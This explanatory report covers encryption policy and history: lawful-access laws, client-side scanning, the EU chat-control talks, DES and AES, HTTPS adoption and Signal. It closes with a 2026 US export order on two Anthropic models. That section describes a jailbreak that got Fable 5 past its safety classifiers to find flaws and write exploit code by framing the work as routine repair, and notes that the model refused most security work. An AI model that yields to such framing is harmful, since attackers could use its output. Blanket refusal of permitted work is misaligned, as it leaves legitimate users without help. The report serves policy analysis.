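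Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, seems to leave some room for this kind of access. It lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. No request or order may require a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness that the company introduces only for a particular person's device or account does not count as systemic.

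The definition can be unclear in practice. A hidden participant joins only one suspect's conversations, but the software that hides him may have to be on everybody's phone. The Act, which has no expiry date, also forbids orders to build a new ability to decrypt. Official reports for its first few years list voluntary requests but no orders to build new abilities. These reports cover the police but not the intelligence agencies, so the public can't tell how much the government has used the Act's strongest power.

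### Scanning before encryption

Child-protection groups want companies to find images of abuse even when there is no known suspect, and neither of the previous designs does that. Many companies already search unencrypted uploads by computing a short fingerprint of each picture, which stays much the same if someone resizes the picture, and comparing it with fingerprints of known abuse images. End-to-end encryption prevents companies from doing this on their own computers. Under client-side scanning, the user's device does it before encrypting the picture.

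Apple announced such a system in August 2021 for photos on their way to iCloud. It would have used only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organizations under different governments. The phone could not determine whether a picture had matched. Apple could examine matching pictures only after an account had about 30, and an employee would check them before Apple reported anyone. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

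That October, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) published *Bugs in our Pockets*, a general case against client-side scanning. They argued that it amounts to bulk surveillance because it searches the devices of people nobody suspects. Whoever controls the list of fingerprints could make the program search for political leaflets too, and users could not tell, because they can't inspect a list of illegal pictures. If the list or the program leaked, offenders could test which altered pictures escape detection, and others could send innocent-looking pictures that trigger false alarms. An attacker who took over the scanner would be inside the device, where everything is readable.

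Levy and Robinson replied in July 2022, in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. They suggested that several child-protection bodies should vouch for the list of material to scan for, so that no single government could add to it. This would make secret additions considerably harder. It would not stop a parliament from openly widening the list, but a parliament could also openly ban encryption. The disagreement is largely about whether to trust such safeguards. With end-to-end encryption alone, a company can't search messages even if a new law requires it, but if a scanner is already on a billion phones, the company can comply by changing the list.

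How well scanning works depends on what it looks for. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day. If a program that looks for known abuse images wrongly flagged one in a million, staff would have to check 1,000 innocent pictures a day, which is manageable. A program that looks for new abuse images, or for adults who are grooming children, has to judge unfamiliar material. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce a million false alarms a day. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, has defended the matching of known images as effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. That defence is much less convincing for detecting new images or grooming.

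### The EU negotiations

In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to search for child abuse material, including in encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), another digest by the anoni.net community, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member governments) had provisionally agreed by June 2026 to exclude encrypted content. They were still negotiating over permanent permission for companies to search unencrypted messages voluntarily.

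A temporary EU rule already allows companies to scan messages voluntarily. In July the Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats from the rule. Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) said this might cause a clash with member states. The final version kept the exclusion and lasts until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages under the rule.

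At least nine governments want the permanent law to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches to be limited to known images and particular users, and approved by a judge. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that by late November the talks had gone so badly that governments were apparently considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, denied having contacted the leaders of the political groups.

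A leak on 1 December then reopened the question of encryption. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, writes that Ireland had proposed removing explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The proposal would not require any company to scan, but a company could choose to, and its users might have no say beyond leaving the service.

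Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against scanning people without suspicion, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU reached a deal "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Government representatives discussed the proposed law on 2 December, and the next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If that session fails, the temporary rule stays in force.

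The EU is separately looking for ways to give police access to encrypted data in criminal cases generally. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised a "technology roadmap" for 2026 that would identify methods of lawful access while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the roadmap was planned for the second quarter of 2026. According to the blog, the Commission did not say it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption, but it did intend to support better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency.

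The Commission planned to consult police, encryption specialists and experts on fundamental rights. EDRi's *Academics technologists and other experts call for a key role* (2025) reproduces a letter in which researchers told the Commission that there was broad scientific agreement against the idea, and that nobody can give the police access to end-to-end encrypted messages without creating weaknesses that criminals and repressive governments could use too. This claim applies most clearly to access built into the product, and less clearly to tools that exploit flaws already in a suspect's phone, such as the one the FBI used to get into Farook's.

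## How strong encryption spread and what it did for security

Two programs can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same cipher, so strong encryption needed shared standards before it could become common. The US government set the two most important ones, DES in 1977 and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. IBM and the NSA settled the design of DES in private, but the government chose AES through an international contest in which anyone could try to break the entries.

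### What the NSA did to DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) was also looking for a cipher, for unclassified government data. Its first public call, in May 1973, drew few responses. IBM submitted a cipher after a second call in August 1974, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it.

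The National Research Council reports that the key shrank from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 in DES. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". A declassified NSA history, quoted by the online library SolarSPELL, states that the agency tried to reduce the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the agency and IBM compromised on 56.

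Critics objected immediately. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine that could search all the keys would cost $10 million to $12 million and need at least six months for each search. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate committee reported that most scientists it consulted considered DES adequate for five to ten years. That estimate was reasonable, since the first known public search succeeded only in 1997. But NIST did not withdraw DES until 2005, seven years after EFF built its key-search machine.

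Critics also suspected that DES had a hidden weakness. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round it looks up bits in eight tables called S-boxes. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in these tables. The reason became clearer in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis.

1. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way.
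2. Before each table lookup, DES flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. It flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them survives whatever the key is. For example, 1010 and 1001 differ in the last two bits. A key of 0110 turns them into 1100 and 1111, which also differ in the last two bits.
3. The tables turn some differences into particular new differences more often than chance would. The attacker follows the likeliest ones from round to round.
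4. When the two encrypted messages differ as predicted, the attacker can deduce some of the key. Repeating this eventually gives the rest.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), by one of the designers of DES, reports that IBM had known about this attack since 1974. The designers chose tables in which, for any given difference between two inputs, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs produced the same difference in the output. They also connected the tables so that any difference soon spread to many of them. As a result, an attacker needs the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which is infeasible in practice. The same attack breaks a version of DES with only eight rounds in minutes on a personal computer.

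Accounts differ on how much of this was the NSA's work. Coppersmith credits IBM and mentions only technical advice from the agency. The Senate committee wrote that the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the tables. According to the agency's own history, it worked closely with IBM to strengthen them. All three accounts contradict the theory that the NSA sabotaged the tables.

IBM kept its design rules secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The secret held for about 16 years, during which users could not tell that the advice on the tables had made DES stronger while the advice on the key had made it weaker. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the experts working in secret had not foreseen and that the tables resisted less well.

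### The contest for AES

By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, and banks depended on them. The agency then announced that after 1988 it would stop endorsing such products and would promote secret, hardware-based ciphers that were incompatible with DES. The banks' alarm helped persuade Congress in 1987 to give NIST responsibility for civilian standards. A few years later NIST lost much of its credibility with cryptographers by sponsoring the Clipper chip.

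Miles Smid, who had managed the escrow programme, also led the work on a replacement for DES. In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Smid (2021) recalls NIST learning from Clipper that a cipher designed and evaluated by the government alone would have trouble winning acceptance. In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher. Entrants had to publish their designs and agree to let everyone use the winner for free, and the winner would receive no money. After discussing key lengths at a public workshop, NIST required 128, 192 and 256 bits to avoid another argument like the one over DES.

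NIST received 15 complete entries from 10 countries. The entrants were among the world's best cryptographers, and each had a motive to find flaws in the others' work. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15, including Deutsche Telekom's entry. In an informal vote there, 77 people wanted the Belgian entry, Rijndael, to go forward and one did not, while one of the broken ciphers got one vote in favour and 86 against.

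Five ciphers reached the final. At the last conference, a panel of their designers had to name the best cipher other than their own, and the four rival teams all chose Rijndael, provided it had more rounds. NIST selected Rijndael in October 2000 without adding rounds.

Smid describes two worries about the NSA. If the agency entered a cipher and won, people would think the contest had been rigged. If it privately reported a classified weakness in an entry, NIST would have to reject the entry without saying why. The NSA did not enter, and it reported no such weakness. In 2003 the government approved AES for its own classified information, requiring one of the two longer key lengths for top secret material. This is good evidence that the NSA then knew of no practical way to break AES, because approving a cipher it could break would have exposed American secrets to any rival who found the same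 method.

The case for an open contest was weak in 1973, because few people outside government knew enough to enter one, as the response to the first call showed. By 1997 universities taught cryptography, and because the government had published DES, researchers had spent 20 years practising on it.

Openness also works only if somebody acts on what outsiders find. NIST kept recommending the random-number generator Dual_EC for six years after outside researchers exposed its weakness.

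### From a few secure pages to most of the web

For years many websites encrypted only their login and payment pages. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler showed why that was not enough by releasing Firesheep, a free browser add-on. After a user logged in, the browser identified itself to a site such as Facebook by sending a short code, unencrypted, with every request. Anyone running Firesheep on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the code and take over the account with a double click. Large sites gradually began encrypting everything, and more followed after the Snowden leaks of 2013.

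Small sites had less reason to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. HTTPS requires a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the site. Without one, an eavesdropper could substitute his own key. Most certificate authorities, the organizations that sign these statements, charged money. Somebody also had to install each certificate by hand and remember to renew it.

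Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), removed both obstacles in 2015. Its certificates are free, and software handles the whole process:

1. A program on the web server requests a certificate for the site's name.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, which the program must place at a particular address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks for the code there. Finding it shows that whoever made the request controls the site.
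4. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate. The program installs it and repeats the process before it expires, usually after 90 days.

ISRG (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates by March 2016, was issuing a million a day by September 2018, and by late 2025 often issued ten million a day. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, writes that Let's Encrypt serves more than 700 million websites.

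Browser makers meanwhile discouraged unencrypted browsing. Google's Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and started trying HTTPS first in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users' permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

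The encrypted share of page loads in Firefox rose from under 30 percent to about 80 percent worldwide in roughly five years, according to browser data that ISRG uses. It has stayed there since, though in the United States it is close to 95 percent. Aas gives a higher starting point of 39 percent. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports higher figures from Google, with 95 to 99 percent of Chrome's page visits using HTTPS since 2020. The two browsers have different users, and some of the unencrypted visits are probably to organizations' internal sites. On either measure, encrypted pages went from a minority to a large majority in about the time that the 40-bit limit had lasted in browsers.

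It is hard to say how much of this Let's Encrypt caused, because the warnings, the leaks and the free certificates all came within a few years of each other. Aas does not claim all the credit. The free certificates probably mattered most for small sites, whose owners could hardly have acted on the browsers' warnings if every certificate had still cost money and taken an afternoon to set up.

### The Signal protocol

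Messaging changed even faster, because a single company could switch over all its users. PGP had offered strong email encryption since 1991, but users had to create, exchange and protect their own keys, and few did. PGP users also kept the same key for years, so anyone who stole a key could use it to read all the old messages they had intercepted.

The Signal protocol, which Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin began developing in 2013, manages keys automatically and uses a new one for every message. The app computes each key from its current secret, using a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The same calculation produces a new secret, and the app deletes the old secret and the used key. Somebody who steals the current secret from the phone therefore can't recover the keys to earlier messages.

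The protocol also limits what a thief can read later. As the two people reply to each other, their phones exchange fresh Diffie–Hellman numbers and mix the results into the secret. A thief who copied the keys once but no longer has access to either phone will soon be unable to read new messages. The company's server stores a supply of public keys for each user so that people can write to someone whose phone is off.

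Marlinspike's small organization published the Signal protocol and its code. WhatsApp began adding it through ordinary app updates in 2014 and finished in April 2016. Facebook Messenger began encrypting chats end-to-end by default in December 2023. PGP had been free for 25 years by the time WhatsApp finished, so making encryption available was clearly not enough to spread it widely, and a company had to make it the default.

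### How much security it bought

Encryption stopped some attacks. Firesheep didn't work against sites that encrypted every page. In 2015 somebody in China altered unencrypted traffic from the search company Baidu so that foreign visitors' browsers flooded the programming site GitHub with requests. The attackers could not have altered properly encrypted pages without a false certificate or access to Baidu's servers.

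Attackers still exploit web traffic that isn't encrypted. In 2023 the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy used his phone to visit some websites without HTTPS. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that equipment in the network had redirected him to a site that tried to install spyware. Decipher quotes Google's warning that "attackers only need a single insecure navigation".

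There is strong evidence that encryption blocks these attacks, because the way they work is well understood, but only poor evidence of how much harm it has prevented. Nobody can count the accounts that thieves would have taken over without encryption, and online crime has grown for other reasons while encryption spread.

The best-known attempt to put a price on the benefits is *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), which NIST commissioned. It estimated that AES had been worth $250 billion to the US economy. The study compared AES with a world where companies still used encryption but with several competing ciphers, so the figure is not the value of encryption itself, though people sometimes take it that way. The benefits it counted were mostly avoided costs, such as slower processing, extra testing to make products work together,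 and additional data breaches caused by the added complexity.

The headline figure is also based on a small survey. The table shows the estimated benefits at each stage of the calculation, with interest added at 7 percent a year up to 2017.

| Who the estimate covers | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|
| 74 respondents who gave usable figures | $3.6 billion |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion |
| Seven sectors of the US economy | $250.6 billion |

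Leech and colleagues got from the second row to the third by dividing each sector's benefits by the respondents' share of its workforce. In health care, 13 respondents employed less than half a percent of the workers, so the study multiplied their benefits by 224. The result, $124 billion, is half the total. The total is much too high if those 13 valued AES more than a typical hospital did, which is likely among people who volunteer for a long survey about encryption.

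The study was cautious in assuming that, without AES, companies would have had to support only one extra cipher, and in leaving out sectors with fewer than ten respondents. Schneier, who co-designed one of the AES finalists, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study's quality. The survey is decent evidence that a common standard saved companies billions of dollars, but it can't support a figure of $250 billion.

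### What it cost the police

Encryption now stops American police from reading many of the messages they intercept. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 486 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption they could not break. The table compares this total with earlier years and combines federal and state cases.

| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Could not decipher it |
|---|---|---|---|
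| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | About 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Of the 2025 wiretaps for which prosecutors submitted data, about 35 percent involved encryption that investigators could not decipher. Prosecutors submitted no data for another 329. Officials predicted this problem for wiretaps in the 1990s, but it arrived some 20 years later than they expected.

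The true loss may be larger. When Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016) and other outlets pointed to the small number of wiretaps that encountered encryption that year, an FBI spokesman replied that agents had learned to recognize where they would meet encryption and did not waste time there (Washington Times, 2016). His explanation would fit the long fall in the number of wiretaps, although the courts attribute much of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration clearing a backlog in 2024.

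However, the figures count wiretaps in which some messages were unreadable. They do not show how often the police got what they needed from other calls, location records or a suspect's online backups. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3 percent in 2025, to 5,633, although there were far fewer wiretaps. The number of cases that failed because of encryption remains unknown, as it was in 1996.

Criminals also use encryption in ransomware attacks, locking a victim's files and demanding payment for the key. An early example, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, used shared-key encryption, and researchers could undo the damage because the program contained everything they needed. Modern ransomware encrypts the files with a fast cipher, often AES, and then encrypts the cipher's key with the attacker's public key. The private key never touches the victim's computer, so researchers can't recover it there. The analysis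 company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, figures that exclude the cost of closed hospitals and factories.

Public-key encryption made ransomware far more effective. But restricting encryption products would have done little to prevent it, because a ransomware author needs only a few pages of published code and would ignore licensing rules. The damage should therefore be attributed to the spread of cryptographic knowledge, which the export rules mostly failed to stop, rather than to the decision to put strong encryption in browsers and phones.

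### DigiNotar and the public logs

Anyone can use AES or HTTPS without permission, but a small number of organizations keep them working. NIST approves ciphers and retires old ones, and it set the post-quantum standards that the internet is now adopting. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla largely decide which certificate authorities browsers trust. For most of the web's history, any of those authorities could issue a certificate for any site, and the site's owner might never find out.

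In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July but told nobody. The interception came to light in late August because Chrome contained a list of Google's genuine keys and warned an Iranian Gmail user that something was wrong.

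Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government took over its operations because many official websites relied on its certificates. The encryption had worked, but the Iranian users had been sending their encrypted messages to the wrong party.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates unless log operators have promised to list them in at least two logs, so a site's owner can search for certificates they did not request. To stop an operator from quietly removing an entry, the log computes a short digest of each certificate, then combines the digests in pairs repeatedly until one remains. Changing any entry changes that final digest. Because each round of pairing halves the number of digests, an outsider needs only about 30 of them to check that a log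 of a billion certificates includes a particular one.

People have caught serious mistakes using the logs. In 2015 the logs showed that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. After learning of more failures, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. But the logs help only if somebody checks them. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025.

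Free certificates have concentrated much of the issuing of certificates in one organization. Let's Encrypt issued about 54 percent of all certificates in early 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). In 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug that affected about 3 million of its certificates and said it would cancel them all within days, as the rules required. It left more than a million in place because cancelling them would have disrupted too many websites.

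Critical shared software can be poorly funded. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the free encryption program used by a large part of the web. The bug affected about half a million trusted sites and let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies began paying for its upkeep only after the bug became public.

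Spreading encryption still required central institutions, and their failures could affect everybody. NIST and the browser makers can reject a cipher or a certificate authority, but they don't choose who may encrypt and, unlike the escrow agents of the 1990s, they hold no copy of anyone's keys. Outsiders can also check much of their work, which is how the failures at Symantec and Fina became known.

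### Attacks on devices and people

Attackers who could no longer read traffic targeted the devices at each end, where messages have to be readable. In 2019, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group reached about 1,400 phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling function. The victim did not have to answer the call. The flaw was in the software around the encryption, and the spyware could read messages after WhatsApp had decrypted them.

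Police did much the same to EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones mainly to criminals. In 2020 French investigators got software onto the phones and used it to collect messages. By June 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide. It is the best counterexample to the claim that strong encryption puts serious criminals out of reach, although few police forces have the skill to do the same and the legal disputes over the evidence lasted for years.

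Attackers often find it easier to deceive users than to break encryption. In February 2025, Google reported that Russian-backed groups were tricking Signal users, many of them in Ukraine, into scanning codes that linked the attackers' devices to the users' accounts. The attackers then received new messages too, even though the encryption still worked. Fraudsters adapted to HTTPS by getting certificates for their fake websites. A certificate confirms only that the browser has reached the site named in the address bar, so a dishonest site can have a valid one. PhishLabs, a security company, found that 84 percent of phishing sites had certificates by the end of 2020.

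These attacks usually take more work per victim than copying unencrypted traffic from a cable, so encryption has made mass surveillance harder even where it has not protected a particular target. It has also made software flaws more valuable to spies and the police, since a flaw in a phone or messaging app is now one of the few ways to read encrypted data.

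## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

By the spring of 2026, AI models could find software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied export controls, which had once covered encryption as a munition, to a product that nobody was shipping abroad. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

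### How Anthropic chose who got Mythos

In April Anthropic had decided not to release an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organizations that could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 others. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the original group at roughly 50 and announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The new members first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put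 the total at more than 200 companies and governments.

Anthropic sought partners whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people by giving a few organizations access, because one repair by Apple or Microsoft reaches everyone who installs the update. It does much less for a hospital that runs its own software. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Axios reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

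In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor any developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to release such abilities to everyone. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone, but it did not mean to release the hacking ability. Fable 5 refused most security work, harmless or not. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners.

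Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation. They blocked requests that were clearly dangerous, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a margin of requests that were probably harmless. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic made the margin wider than in any earlier release, knowing this would frustrate users.

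### From release to withdrawal

On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent by phone that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 to do work it should have refused. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and its cloud business was a Glasswing partner.

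The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond. Officials told Axios they spent hours the next morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat (*Axios' How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable (2026)*). According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything.

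The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic gave either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

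The order was aimed at foreigners but also restricted Americans, because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Export rules had also affected Americans in the 1990s, with 40-bit browsers. The new order worked far faster than the old rules because Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers controlled, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it.

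| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Closed to all customers | Closed to all customers |
| 26 June | Still closed | Open to organizations on a government list |
| 30 June | Licence rule withdrawn; public access back the next day | Licence rule withdrawn; Anthropic still discussing wider access with the government |

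The exemption of 26 June covered the listed organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list was much shorter than Glasswing's membership. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" and reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month.

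Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence rule if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, but its description of the terms is consistent with the press reports.

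Anthropic's own announcement went further, promising government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order that made this kind of cooperation voluntary and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government had previously used export permission as a bargaining tool to promote key recovery.

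### Why treating remote use as an export was new

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the 12 June document as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

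Lutnick cited two sources of authority:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

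The most doubtful step was to treat remote use of a model as an export. A foreigner who downloaded PGP received the program itself, whereas someone abroad who uses Fable 5 exchanges text with Anthropic's computers and never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. This suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that already exists.

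Mayer Brown raises other difficulties. The January 2025 AI export rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights (its trained parameters) but not the model itself. The law also defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but he also applied it to Canadians and Britons.

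On a narrower reading, which is more favorable to the government, the department was trying to control dangerous outputs the model could produce, such as exploits, and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

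On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington over the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's developers included Canadians working in Canada, whom the order would have barred even if Anthropic could have checked nationality. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 law allowed. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, so no judge decided whether remote use is an export. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had ended in much the same way.

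### What the bypass showed

The government has not published its evidence. The fullest public accounts of Amazon's report come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

By both accounts, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws by presenting the work as ordinary software repair. In one case, the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris describes the result as scripts for testing repairs. Both descriptions may fit the same code, because a good way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails.

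Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but Anthropic named the models, so other researchers with the report could check it.

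Despite this argument, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Their case is stronger than the contents of Amazon's report suggest. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April, and researchers found a way past the safeguards within days. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably find a "universal" jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. If officials wait for that to happen before they act, they may be too late.

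Anthropic replied that a small bypass is poor evidence of a large one. It had blocked so many harmless requests partly so that a user who got past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless work. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic also said that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The testers' assessment counts heavily against the order, though only Anthropic has reported it publicly.

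To settle such arguments in future, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero for added ability. Officials who feared what might come next would probably still have objected, because the scale measures jailbreaks that people have already found.

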